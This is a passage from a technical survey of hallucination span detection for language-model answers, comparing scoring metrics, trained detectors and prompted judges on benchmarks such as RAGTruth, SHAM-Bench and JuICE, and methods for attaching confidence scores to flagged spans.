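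Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko (2026), in *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions*, built a detector on a version of Google's Gemma 4 that reads text from left to right. They showed it each answer twice, so that when it read the second copy it already knew how the answer ended. To test whether this helped, they also trained a version that saw the answer only once. These are the results on 157 English answers that they had kept aside:

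| Version | IoU, all answers | IoU, faulty answers | Clean answers left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer shown twice | 0.385 | 0.294 | 24 of 33 |
| Answer shown once | 0.376 | 0.235 | 30 of 33 |
| Nothing marked | 0.210 | 0 | 33 of 33 |

The last column follows from the other two, because every clean answer left unmarked adds exactly 1 to the total. Clean answers supplied 40% of the first version's score and 51% of the second's. The first version was clearly better at locating errors, but the second left more clean answers unmarked, so their overall IoU was almost the same. Kulakov and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact gap in locating errors is uncertain, but the first version was also better at this on their other set of English answers.

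The rule also rewards a judge for staying silent when it is unsure. Suppose the judge thinks an answer is clean with probability p, and its average IoU is m when it marks a faulty answer. Marking nothing earns p on average, and marking something earns (1 − p) × m. Silence is therefore the better choice whenever

p > m ÷ (1 + m)

If m is one third, marking no spans gives a higher expected score whenever p is above one quarter. To maximize its score, a judge should then mark nothing in an answer that it thinks is 70% likely to contain an error, which would be a bad decision for most users. This incentive may partly explain why the SHROOM-Visions systems marked no spans in 30.7–46.0% of answers, far more than the share that had no errors, though the systems may also have missed the errors.

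The score for marking nothing depends on how the organisers chose the answers. *SKstars at SHROOM* (2026), another entry, reports that 74.7% of the English training answers contained a marked span, so marking nothing would have scored about 0.25 there instead of 0.155. In a product where 80% of answers are clean, a judge that never marks anything would score 0.80, higher than every system in either competition.

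When the characters are pooled, a clean answer with no flags earns no credit, because it adds nothing to the numerator or denominator. False alarms on clean answers still lower the score, and marking more text lowers it more. Under the averaging rule, flagging one word of a clean answer lowers the score as much as flagging all of it. It is clearer to report both the average IoU on faulty answers and the share of clean answers that the judge left unmarked. Vázquez and colleagues similarly suggest adding a separate measure for empty answers.

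### Which measure to use

The best measure depends on how the flags will be used. If a program will delete or replace the flagged text, every character matters, so character precision and recall are the most useful measures. They should be reported separately because low precision means the program will delete correct words, while low recall means it will leave parts of errors behind. Exact matching makes sense when the boundaries are fixed in advance, as with dates in a form, but it is too strict for phrases that people mark in different ways.

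For an editor who reads each flag and decides what to change, finding every separate error matters more than avoiding a few extra flagged words. The measure should therefore give each error the same weight, regardless of length. The average coverage used in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* does this, and it doesn't give full credit for matching a single character of a longer error. Span Coverage F1 also works if reported with IoU.

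Correlation with soft labels suits a system that has to predict how many readers would object to a passage. It is less suitable when annotators disagree because some of them missed an error. For example, a wrong date gets a soft label of only 0.33 if one of three annotators notices it.

The average IoU on faulty answers and the false-alarm rate on clean ones help more in choosing between two judges than a combined score does. The test set also needs enough answers to tell the judges apart. When Vázquez and colleagues repeatedly resampled the SHROOM-Visions test set, the 95% interval for the English winner's IoU ran from 0.39 to 0.58, and its rank by IoU ranged from first to seventh.

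## How accurately prompted judges and trained detectors locate errors

A small detector trained on labelled answers can locate errors better than a much larger prompted model if the new answers resemble the ones it was trained on. On other kinds of text, a prompted judge that reasons before it answers usually does better. Neither is very accurate. On *RAGTruth*, the highest F1 among the systems compared below is 0.63, from a system trained on *RAGTruth* answers.

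### How a trained detector marks tokens

*LettuceDetect* uses ModernBERT, an encoder model that processes text but doesn't generate it. The input combines the source, the question and the answer, up to 4,096 tokens. The encoder uses context from both directions, so the result for each answer token can depend on the source and on later words. A final layer gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported, and a program joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into one span.

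These invented probabilities show how that works for one phrase in the penicillin answer:

| Token | turn | it | into | a | usable | drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector returns two flags, "turn it into" and "usable drug", because "a" scores just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 gives one flag on the whole phrase, and raising it to 0.75 leaves only "turn" and "usable drug". The threshold therefore affects where flags start and end as well as how much text they cover. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) also uses ModernBERT but sets the threshold at 0.68, the value that gave the best F1 on answers reserved for tuning.

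A token detector doesn't quote anything, so it avoids the copying errors that affect prompted judges. It also takes little compute to run. The larger version of *LettuceDetect* has 396 million parameters and checks 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. However, a token detector's flags don't come with a reason, so an editor has to work out what is wrong.

Other detectors write out the faulty text, as a prompted judge does. *RAGTruth* trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta, to list the faulty passages in an answer. FAVA, a 2024 detector based on Llama 2 7B, copies the answer and puts markers around the unsupported words.

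### Where the training labels come from

| Detector | Underlying model | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| *LettuceDetect* | ModernBERT | People marked real errors |
| *RAGTruth* detector | Llama 2 13B | People marked the same errors |
| PsiloQA detector | ModernBERT | GPT-4o marked real errors |
| FAVA | Llama 2 7B | A model inserted errors into correct passages |

For *RAGTruth*, two people marked errors in each of nearly 18,000 answers, and a third reviewed the answers where they differed considerably. The two agreed on 78.8% of spans. They also marked details that the source didn't mention, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards, even if these might be true. A detector trained on their marks will probably mark such details too.

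Human labels are expensive, so Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, automated the labeling to build a dataset called PsiloQA. GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia passages, and 24 other models answered them without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and marked the differences. Marking about 70,000 answers in 14 languages cost about $535. The team estimates that human labels for the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, about 6,000 answers, cost about $3,000.

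To check the labels, three people marked 100 of the English answers. GPT-4o's marks had an IoU of 0.71 with the text that at least one person marked, while the people's marks had an average IoU of 0.77 with one another. GPT-4o therefore did nearly as well as a person, but it had a correct answer to compare against, which a judge often lacks in practice.

### Training by reward

Detectors that write out the faulty text usually learn by imitating correct lists. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, used reinforcement learning instead, which lets a model try different responses and rewards the better ones. For each training answer, the model made 16 attempts, each with some reasoning and a list of faulty spans. A program scored each list by its character F1 against the human marks, then compared it with the other attempts:

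advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

As with the Mu-SHROOM score, an empty list earned the full reward of 1 on a clean answer, while small boundary errors on a faulty answer greatly reduced the reward. The model therefore learned to flag too little. Lowering the reward for clean answers wouldn't have helped. If one of four attempts earns 1 and the rest earn 0, changing the 1 to 0.5 also halves the average and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

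Su and colleagues halved the advantages for error-free answers during reinforcement learning. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised recall from 0.473 to 0.512 and lowered precision from 0.649 to 0.629. The average F1 over three tasks rose from 0.542 to 0.559. A model of the same size trained by imitation scored 0.501.

*SOPO* addresses hard examples, where every attempt by the smaller model may score zero, leaving it nothing to learn from. When an attempt scores poorly, a larger model with access to the correct marks may provide a hint that identifies the faulty step and includes a guiding question, without revealing the answer. Allowing hints to reveal facts from the answer reduced F1 from 0.633 to 0.617, apparently because the smaller model then overfit the training examples.

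Rewards based on span overlap require reliable span labels. *HalluScope* (2026), which checks models that handle images as well as text, can use such a reward because it has labelled spans. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trains a detector on errors that a small model makes up, and rewards only a correct verdict because small models can't reliably mark the errors they insert. In *RLSeek*, Huang, Wen and colleagues found that wrong predictions by reasoning detectors were strongly associated with reasoning that wasn't explicitly based on the source.

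The next table compares trained detectors with prompted models on *RAGTruth*, using pooled characters. The last column is recall divided by precision, which is the number of characters flagged for each character that people marked.

| System | Type | Precision | Recall | F1 | Text flagged ÷ text marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SOPO*, 4B | Trained by reward | 0.673 | 0.598 | 0.633 | 0.9 |
| *LettuceDetect*, large | Token detector | 0.649 | 0.540 | 0.589 | 0.8 |
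| Su and colleagues, 14B | Trained by reward | 0.605 | 0.563 | 0.583 | 0.9 |
| *RAGTruth* detector, 13B | Trained by imitation | 0.556 | 0.502 | 0.527 | 0.9 |
| o3 | Prompted | 0.438 | 0.632 | 0.518 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | Prompted | 0.328 | 0.677 | 0.442 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted | 0.307 | 0.711 | 0.429 | 2.3 |

GPT-5 found more of the marked text than any trained detector but flagged more than twice as much text as the annotators did. The instructions probably explain part of the gap. In the prompts they print, Su and colleagues ask for hallucinated spans without defining a hallucination or requesting short spans, whereas the trained detectors had thousands of examples of what these annotators mark. Clearer instructions might help the prompted models a lot.

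### SHAM-Bench

A fairer comparison needs texts that the trained detectors haven't learned from. *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane's collection of 6,461 texts, covers six tasks: answering questions with a supplied source, answering questions without one, describing businesses from structured data, writing biographies, summarizing, and translating. Huang and Lane calculated a token F1 for each text, averaged the scores within each task, and weighted the six tasks equally.

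| Task | *RAGTruth* detector | GPT-5 mini | *LettuceDetect* | FAVA | PsiloQA detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a source | 0.865 | 0.603 | 0.833 | 0.696 | 0.072 |
| Data to text | 0.654 | 0.528 | 0.614 | 0.243 | 0.089 |
| Summaries | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.541 | 0.376 | 0.359 |
| Questions without a source | 0.367 | 0.402 | 0.324 | 0.319 | 0.338 |
| Biographies | 0.354 | 0.525 | 0.198 | 0.244 | 0.363 |
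| Translations | 0.398 | 0.435 | 0.382 | 0.411 | 0.216 |
| Average, all six tasks | 0.518 | 0.498 | 0.482 | 0.381 | 0.239 |
| Average, last three tasks | 0.373 | 0.454 | 0.301 | 0.325 | 0.306 |

The *RAGTruth* detector comes first overall because of the tasks it was trained on. All the texts in the top two rows, and a quarter of the summaries, come from the *RAGTruth* test set. On the three tasks without any *RAGTruth* texts, GPT-5 mini is well ahead. Its scores also vary least across the tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the *RAGTruth* detector. When Huang and Lane scored whole sentences instead of exact spans, GPT-5 mini led 0.691 to 0.638.

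The *RAGTruth* detector scored 0.865 on its own question-answering data but only 0.435 on the English Mu-SHROOM answers. GPT-5 mini scored 0.603 and 0.642 on the same two sets. However, the 0.865 overstates how well the detector locates errors. Huang and Lane report scores well above zero on texts without any marked errors, so *SHAM-Bench* evidently gives a score of 1 when a detector leaves a clean text unmarked.

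Su and colleagues count 715 clean answers among the 875 in the *RAGTruth* question-answering test, and *SHAM-Bench* also has 875 answers. A program that never marks anything would therefore score about 0.82 on this test, 0.05 below the *RAGTruth* detector and far above GPT-5 mini. *LettuceDetect* compared the systems on characters pooled across answers, which gives no credit for leaving clean answers unmarked. On that measure, the *RAGTruth* detector scored 0.582 on this task and *LettuceDetect* scored 0.644. The *RAGTruth* detector does lose accuracy on new data, but by less than the fall from 0.865 to 0.435 suggests.

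About 38% of the collection comes from a 2021 dataset of summaries and translations, many of them written by systems that predate today's language models. Errors in current models' answers may be subtler and therefore harder to mark.

### Why detectors flag too much or too little

The PsiloQA detector and *LettuceDetect* both use ModernBERT, so most of the difference between them probably comes from their training data. Huang and Lane trained the PsiloQA detector only on the English part of the dataset, and they report that 96% of those training examples contain errors. Rykov and colleagues count about 14,000 clean answers in the full dataset, a fifth of the total, so clean answers must be much more common in the other languages.

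A detector trained on such data learns that nearly every answer contains an error. Suppose a feature is twice as common in faulty answers as in clean ones. If 96% of answers are faulty, the odds of an error are 24 to 1 before seeing the feature and 48 to 1 after, a probability of 98%. In the *RAGTruth* question-answering test, which has 160 faulty answers and 715 clean ones, the same feature gives a probability of 31%. Training pushes a detector's probabilities in this direction, though the detector doesn't do the calculation explicitly.

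The PsiloQA detector scored 0.556 on the English Mu-SHROOM answers, nearly all of which contain errors, and beat both detectors trained on *RAGTruth*. It scored 0.072 on the *RAGTruth* questions, so it must have flagged at least one span in more than 90% of the error-free answers.

On summaries, the *RAGTruth* detector instead flags too little. Most of its training summaries had few or no marked words, and it marked about as little in datasets with many more errors. On the summaries from the 2021 dataset, its recall was 0.42, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5 mini. But the share of faulty examples in the training data can't explain all of its mistakes, because the same detector flagged too much on Mu-SHROOM, with a recall of 0.76 and a precision of only 0.37. One possible reason is that it flagged correct details missing from the evidence GPT-5 had retrieved for those answers.

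Su and colleagues gave faulty examples extra weight so that faulty and clean answers counted equally in training. Huang and Lane argue that such balancing isn't enough, and that the training data should also reflect how often errors occur where the detector will be used. That rate depends heavily on which model writes the answers. In *RAGTruth*, annotators found errors in 66% of the answers from Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, but in only 14% of those from GPT-4. A detector trained on answers from weak models could therefore raise many false alarms when checking a stronger model's answers.

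### What reasoning adds

Huang and Lane also tested three prompted models with and without reasoning:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.425 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.298 | 0.442 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.383 | 0.425 |

Much of the gain came from wrongly flagging clean texts less often. On texts without marked errors, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.13 to 0.67. More than half of its overall improvement came from questions with a source, where most answers are clean. GPT-5 mini gained most on descriptions written from structured data (0.321 to 0.528) and very little on questions without a source (0.386 to 0.402).

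Reasoning did not help in every case, although Huang and Lane write that it helped every model on every task. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B did slightly worse on biographies and translations, and OLMo's score fell from 0.670 to 0.539 on questions with a source. The OLMo comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than the others because it uses two separately trained versions of the model.

Su and colleagues found almost no benefit from asking older models to reason. On *RAGTruth*, the F1 of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.160 to 0.162, and that of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.294 to 0.273. These models had no special training in reasoning, and the F1 measure gave no credit for leaving clean answers unmarked. But when the researchers ran each model up to 100 times and kept the best attempt, the results were much better with reasoning than without. This isn't a usable method, because picking the best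 attempt requires knowing the correct spans. It shows, however, that the models sometimes reasoned their way to the right spans, and reinforcement learning can make those attempts more common.

### The errors that GPT-5 mini missed

On *SHAM-Bench*, flags from GPT-5 mini with reasoning overlapped 7,542 of the 10,066 human-marked spans (74.9%), a lenient count because one shared word is enough. Flags shorter than the human mark were 31 words shorter on average, so the judge sometimes found only a small part of a long error.

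Huang and Lane asked GPT-5.4 to explain the other 2,524 spans:

| Explanation | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error by the annotators | 64% |
| Overgeneralization | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

If the 64% is right, about 1,600 of the human marks (16%) are wrong or doubtful. The judge would then have touched 89% of the sound marks, compared with 75% of all marks, assuming that every mark it touched was sound. Some marks are certainly bad, and 16% is plausible because the two *RAGTruth* annotators disagreed on about a fifth of spans.

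The exact figure deserves little trust, however. No expert checked GPT-5.4's decisions, and Huang and Lane describe the percentages as approximate. The category is also broad, covering duplicate marks, fragments and reasonable inferences as well as plain mistakes. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 mini come from the same company, and such models tend to make the same mistakes, so GPT-5.4 may have dismissed real errors that it would also have missed. In a better test, people would review a mix of spans that the judge had missed and spans that it had found, without knowing which were which.

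### Newer models and cultural errors

The prompted models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. *JuICE* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, on a harder kind of error. These errors are passages in stories, creative ideas and practical advice that would seem wrong to someone from the country concerned. For example, a story set in Indonesia might use the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

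The test has 1,050 responses about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and the countries' main languages. Two native speakers and two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, marked errors in each response. Each speaker then checked the errors the other had found, and both checked those the models had found. The dataset keeps the 7,470 errors that every checker accepted. *JuICE* counts an error as found if a judge's flag has a word-level IoU above 0.2 with the marked span.

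| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The test may favour Google's and OpenAI's models, because earlier versions of them helped find the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top scorer, also merged and rewrote the annotations. On the errors that people had found, no judge had a recall above 0.48. The highest F1 on that set was 0.26, but this understates the judges' performance, because correct flags on errors that only the models had found count as false alarms.

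The judges were best at finding checkable mistakes. Among the six with the highest F1, recall was 0.38–0.69 for wrong facts about a culture and 0.25–0.55 for words with the wrong associations. It was lowest, at 0.19–0.31, for missing cultural context, which is consistent with judges' difficulty with omissions in medical notes. Checking separate claims against Wikipedia worked even less well, with an F1 of only 0.20 against the human marks, because encyclopedias rarely cover what a smell means to people.

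These results are weak evidence of how well the newer models check facts against a source, because the judges in *JuICE* had only the request and the response. The closest evidence is the *RAGTruth* test by Kumar and colleagues, where no judge scored above 0.48 when given the source, not even Claude Opus 4.8. None of these studies tested GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, so the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

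In *JuICE*, giving Gemma 4 31B definitions of the error types and worked examples improved F1 by only 0.01. Recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52. When the examples showed only factual and grammatical mistakes, the model found fewer errors in four of the five subtler categories.

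## Obtaining a confidence score for each span

A program can get a confidence score for a flag in four main ways. It can ask the judge for a number, read the probability of the word in which the judge gives its verdict, count how many repeated runs flag the same words, or count how many different judges do. These methods can give quite different scores for the same flag, as in this invented example for "1929" in the penicillin answer:

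| Method | Result | Score | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | "95" on a scale from 0 to 100 | 0.95 | None beyond the marking call |
| Verdict token | "yes" has probability 0.72, "no" has 0.08 | 0.90 | One short call per flag |
| Repeated runs | 9 of 12 runs flag it | 0.75 | 12 |
| Different judges | 4 of 5 judges flag it, two of them with less than full confidence | 0.67 | 5 |

A program that deletes every span scored above 0.8 would delete the date under the first two methods and keep it under the others.

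### The writer's own uncertainty

The uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer is a separate quantity. As a model writes, it gives each token a probability, and a low one can be a sign of guesswork. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, use these probabilities to find the weakest point in an answer. They average the token probabilities within each word, average each word with its neighbour, and keep the lowest pair:

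risk = −log(lowest average of two neighbouring words)

Suppose the model that wrote the answer gave "in" a probability of 0.9, the two tokens of "1929" 0.7 and 0.3, and "at" 0.8. The year averages 0.5, so "in 1929" averages 0.70 and "1929 at" averages 0.65. If 0.65 is the lowest score of any pair in the answer, the risk is −log 0.65, or 0.43.

Averaging over the whole answer would hide the year's lower score: if the other 32 words averaged 0.9, the answer would average 0.89. Using only the least likely token can give a correct answer a low score, because that token may belong to a rare name. When Llama 2 7B answered questions about short passages, the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.39 with the whole-answer average, 0.75 with the least likely token and 0.84 with the lowest-scoring pair. On another set of questions, the least likely token did slightly better than the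 pair (0.76 versus 0.75).

None of this measures whether a flag is right. Fleming published the finding in 1929, so that year may appear beside his name many times in a model's training data, and the model may give it a probability near 1. A judge given the Nobel page can be just as confident that the year is wrong. Asking the writer the same question several times doesn't solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues point out that agreement among its answers measures stability, not correctness. The writer's probabilities can help decide which words to check first, but the score on a flag should come from a judge that has been given the evidence.

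### Asking the judge for a number

The simplest method is to prompt the judge for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and divide it by 100. This adds only a few tokens per flag and works with any chat service.

The prompt can define what the numbers mean. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, gives the judge a scale divided into bands. A score of 95–100 means no other interpretation is possible, 70–84 means good evidence supports the verdict but some ambiguity remains, and 45–54 means either verdict could be defended. The score is the judge's confidence in its chosen verdict, so a program needs both the score and the verdict to calculate the probability of an error. For example, if the judge decides with a confidence of 90 that a statement is supported, the probability of an error is 0.10.

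The judge can express its confidence in words instead of numbers. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) have the judge choose from five levels, then turn its choice into a number. The top level, "Certain", counts as 1, and each level below it counts for 0.25 less: first "Mostly Certain", then "Somewhat Certain", then "Uncertain", and finally "Likely Incorrect", which counts as 0. These scores measure confidence that the output is correct, so the score for an error is 1 minus the value. The equal steps are a convention, and outputs rated "Mostly Certain" could turn out to be right 60% or 95% of the time.

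Models' stated confidence scores tend to be too high and to bunch at a few round values. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions. GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence averaged 0.91 and its calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.84, so it must have been wrong on nearly every question.

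#### Where the inflated numbers come from

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked inside two models with 3 billion parameters to find out what produces high confidence ratings. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers repeated the rating step with the correct answer in place of the model's own. They measured how strongly the model favoured high numbers such as 85 and 90 over low ones such as 10 and 20 just before it wrote the rating. They then studied the cases in which the model was less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one.

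A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, produces most of the models' inflated confidence. Cutting 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections in each model removed 74–79% of the inflation. The components were largely the same across different sets of questions, which suggests that the inflation doesn't depend much on the subject.

Adjusting the ten most important components while the model wrote its confidence rating reduced the calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama 3.2. This doesn't show that the new ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, because a model that gives every answer the same rating is well calibrated if that rating matches its accuracy. The method requires access to the model's internals. The models rated their own short answers, so it is unknown whether the same components inflate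 a judge's confidence in the spans it flags.

### A warning and two arguments

Changing the prompt is much easier than changing the model. Hsiao added two ingredients to a prompt that already contained the banded scale:

- **A warning about past overconfidence.** The prompt tells the judge, "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations." It asks the judge to look for reasons it might be wrong before giving a high number. A second warning says that the judge is especially overconfident when it answers "False", meaning that the source doesn't support the text.
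- **Arguments for both sides.** The judge first argues for "True", then for "False", quoting evidence for each, and only then gives its verdict and number.

For the date in the penicillin answer, an adapted prompt could read:

> You have been overconfident in past evaluations, especially when you called something an error. First argue that "1929" is an error, quoting the evidence. Then argue that it is correct. Decide which it is, and state your confidence in that decision from 0 to 100.

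The best argument for the date is that Fleming published the finding that year, but a strict reader would still reject it. The argument for the Nobel clause is much stronger because everything in the clause is true, so that argument should lower the score on the clause's flag more.

Hsiao tested the prompts on ten models and nine tasks, with 300 examples per task. In each example, the judge decided whether a source supported a given sentence, statement or claim. With both ingredients, the calibration error fell for all ten models. The next table shows six of them:

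| Judge | Scale only | With the warning | With the warning and both arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 7.1% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.9% | 11.2% |

The warning reduced the error for every model, while arguing both sides without the warning barely changed it. For GPT-5.4, the warning alone reduced the error by 5.6 percentage points, but adding the arguments raised it by 2.0 points.

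The arguments do make the scores more varied. With only the scale, most models used a few values near the ends. This variety helps a program rank flags if the real errors get the higher scores. With the two ingredients together, the balanced accuracy of the verdicts fell by an average of 1.8 percentage points for the five older models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and rose by 0.7 for the five newer ones. For a current judge, the warning is worth including by default, but the arguments are worth testing on labelled flags first.

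Hsiao's judges assessed texts they were given, whereas a span marker finds spans itself and returns only those it flags as errors. An average over all texts can hide a large calibration error on the flagged ones. Suppose a judge reads 100 claims. It labels 80 as supported with a confidence of 0.95, and 76 of them are, so those scores are perfectly calibrated. It labels the other 20 as errors with a confidence of 0.90, but only 12 are. The gap for those 20 is 30 percentage points, yet the overall calibration error is only 6 points. Hsiao's extra warning about "False" verdicts is aimed at such cases, but the published averages don't show how well it worked on them.

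### The probability of the verdict token

A program can also ask "Is this span an error?" and read the probabilities that the judge gave to "yes" and "no" before it answered:

score = P(yes) ÷ [P(yes) + P(no)]

If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" a probability of 0.08, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. Dividing by the sum excludes the remaining 0.20, which went to other tokens. The judge writes only one word, but the score is fine-grained instead of a round number.

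For several years, researchers generally preferred token probabilities to stated numbers. In 2023, a method called G-Eval used them to keep ratings from bunching together. If a judge rates a summary from 1 to 5, G-Eval multiplies each rating by its probability and adds the results, so a judge split evenly between 3 and 4 gives 3.5. Most of the evidence for preferring token probabilities comes from older models. Hsiao compared G-Eval with stated confidence in four GPT models, using news summaries that experts had rated. The stated scores' agreement with the experts improved with each generation, while G-Eval's went up and down. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the stated scores were also more reliable than G-Eval's on qualities that the experts disagreed about.

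Token probabilities have also become harder to get. According to Hsiao, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and Google withdrew them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro. OpenAI returns them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations, and for at most 5 candidate tokens, down from 20. If "no" isn't among the five, a program can't calculate the score exactly. Open-weight models still provide all the probabilities.

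The scores can also be poor when they are available. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, write biographies, split them into claims and rate each claim. They checked the claims against Wikipedia and compared three kinds of score:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.74 |
| Average log probability of the claim's tokens | 0.69 |
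| Probability of "True" as the verdict | 0.35 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so a lower score means the verdict probability tended to be higher for false claims than for true ones. The model was rating its own claims without evidence, and a judge with sources might do better. Goh and Mueller also tried token probabilities in their system for checking extracted data, and found them too overconfident and noisy to be useful. One likely reason is that when a judge reasons before it answers, the reasoning has already settled the verdict. The final token mostly repeats that verdict, so its probability no longer reflects the earlier uncertainty.

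### The share of repeated runs

A judge that marks the same answer several times won't always mark the same words. The share of runs that mark a character can serve as its score:

score of a character = runs that mark it ÷ all runs

*CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* uses 12 runs, so a span such as "1929" scores 0.75 if 9 of them flag it. To make the runs differ, a second model generates a different role for each one, all suited to checking the facts in the question. Each run first writes its own answer to the question, so the roles are meant to draw on different parts of the model's knowledge. The team didn't test how much the roles contributed.

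The method suits the Mu-SHROOM competition because its score is the share of runs that marked a span, and the competition's soft labels are the share of human annotators who did. The team did rank better on correlation with the soft labels than on overlap with the hard labels. Marking the data for one language cost about $10 with GPT-4o and $0.15 with DeepSeek-V3.

If a judge flags the date in 9 of 12 runs, the long-run rate at which it flags that date could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.91. More runs would narrow this range, but they wouldn't show how often the judge is right. If it makes the same factual error in every run, a correct phrase can score 1.0.

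#### When the boundaries differ

Runs that find the same error often mark different words, just as human annotators do. In the penicillin answer, suppose that 5 of 12 runs mark "turn it into a usable drug", 2 mark everything from "Fleming" to "drug", 2 mark only "usable drug", and 3 mark nothing there:

| Words | Runs that mark them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming went on to | 2 of 12 | 0.17 |
| turn it into a | 7 of 12 | 0.58 |
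| usable drug | 9 of 12 | 0.75 |

An editor needs one flag with one score. A program can first set the span's boundaries by keeping the characters that score above 0.5, which leaves "turn it into a usable drug". It can then score the span by taking the lowest character score (0.58), the average over the 26 characters (0.65), or the highest (0.75).

The order of these steps matters if the program uses the average. Suppose 6 of the 9 runs that flag the date mark "1929" and 3 mark "in 1929". The year scores 0.75 and "in" scores 0.25. If the program keeps the longer span, the average falls from 0.75 to 0.54, even though the same 9 runs found the error.

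Counting the runs that mark any part of the span avoids this and gives 0.75 for both errors. It also fits the definition of the confidence score better, because the score concerns whether the flag marks a real error, not whether its boundaries are exact. However, this method also counts runs that flag the whole sentence for another reason. Counting only flags that give the same reason can reduce this problem.

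Grouping by reason also helps when the marks don't overlap. If 5 of 12 runs mark only "turn it into" and another 4 mark only "usable drug", no character scores above 0.42, so a cutoff of 0.5 would drop an error that 9 runs found.

### Agreement among different judges

Repeated runs of one model tend to miss the same errors, so a committee of different models should give a more informative count. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) uses a committee of five judges for answers about images, based on models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families. Four were fine-tuned, each on a different sample of labelled answers, and the fifth was given six examples in its prompt.

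Each judge tags the faulty words with one of three confidence levels, worth about 0.33, 0.67 and 1, for how likely a panel of three people would be to agree with the mark. A program then projects all the marks onto characters and combines them:

score of a character = sum of the confidence values from the judges that marked it ÷ number of all judges

If four of the five judges mark "1929", two with a confidence of 1 and two with 0.67, the score is 3.33 ÷ 5, or 0.67. Dividing by all five judges keeps the score low when few of them mark a span. If only one judge marks "London", with a confidence of 1, the score is 0.20. Dividing by only the judges that marked each span would give "London" a score of 1.0, higher than the 0.83 for "1929".

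The committee keeps characters that at least two judges marked and joins neighbouring ones into a span if they have the same error type and score. When judges disagree about where an error starts or ends, the committee therefore splits it into several spans with different scores. This suits a competition scored by character but would be awkward for an editor.

The two-vote rule worked better than requiring one vote or three. In English, the overlap with human marks on a labelled test set was 0.358 with one vote, 0.393 with two and 0.379 with three. In the competition, the committee's correlation with the annotators' marks ranked first in French, Italian and Chinese, and second in English.

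Ehsan and colleagues also compared the number of judges that flagged a character with the number of annotators, out of three, who had marked it. The next table converts both to shares:

| Judges that flagged the character | Share of judges | Average share of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 4% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 15% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 25% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 51% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 69% |

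The two shares rise together, so a committee's count is useful for ranking, but it is too high as a probability except when no judge flags the character. Part of the gap comes from disagreement among the annotators, since 80–86% of the faulty characters were marked by only one of the three. Part of it probably comes from errors that the judges share, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

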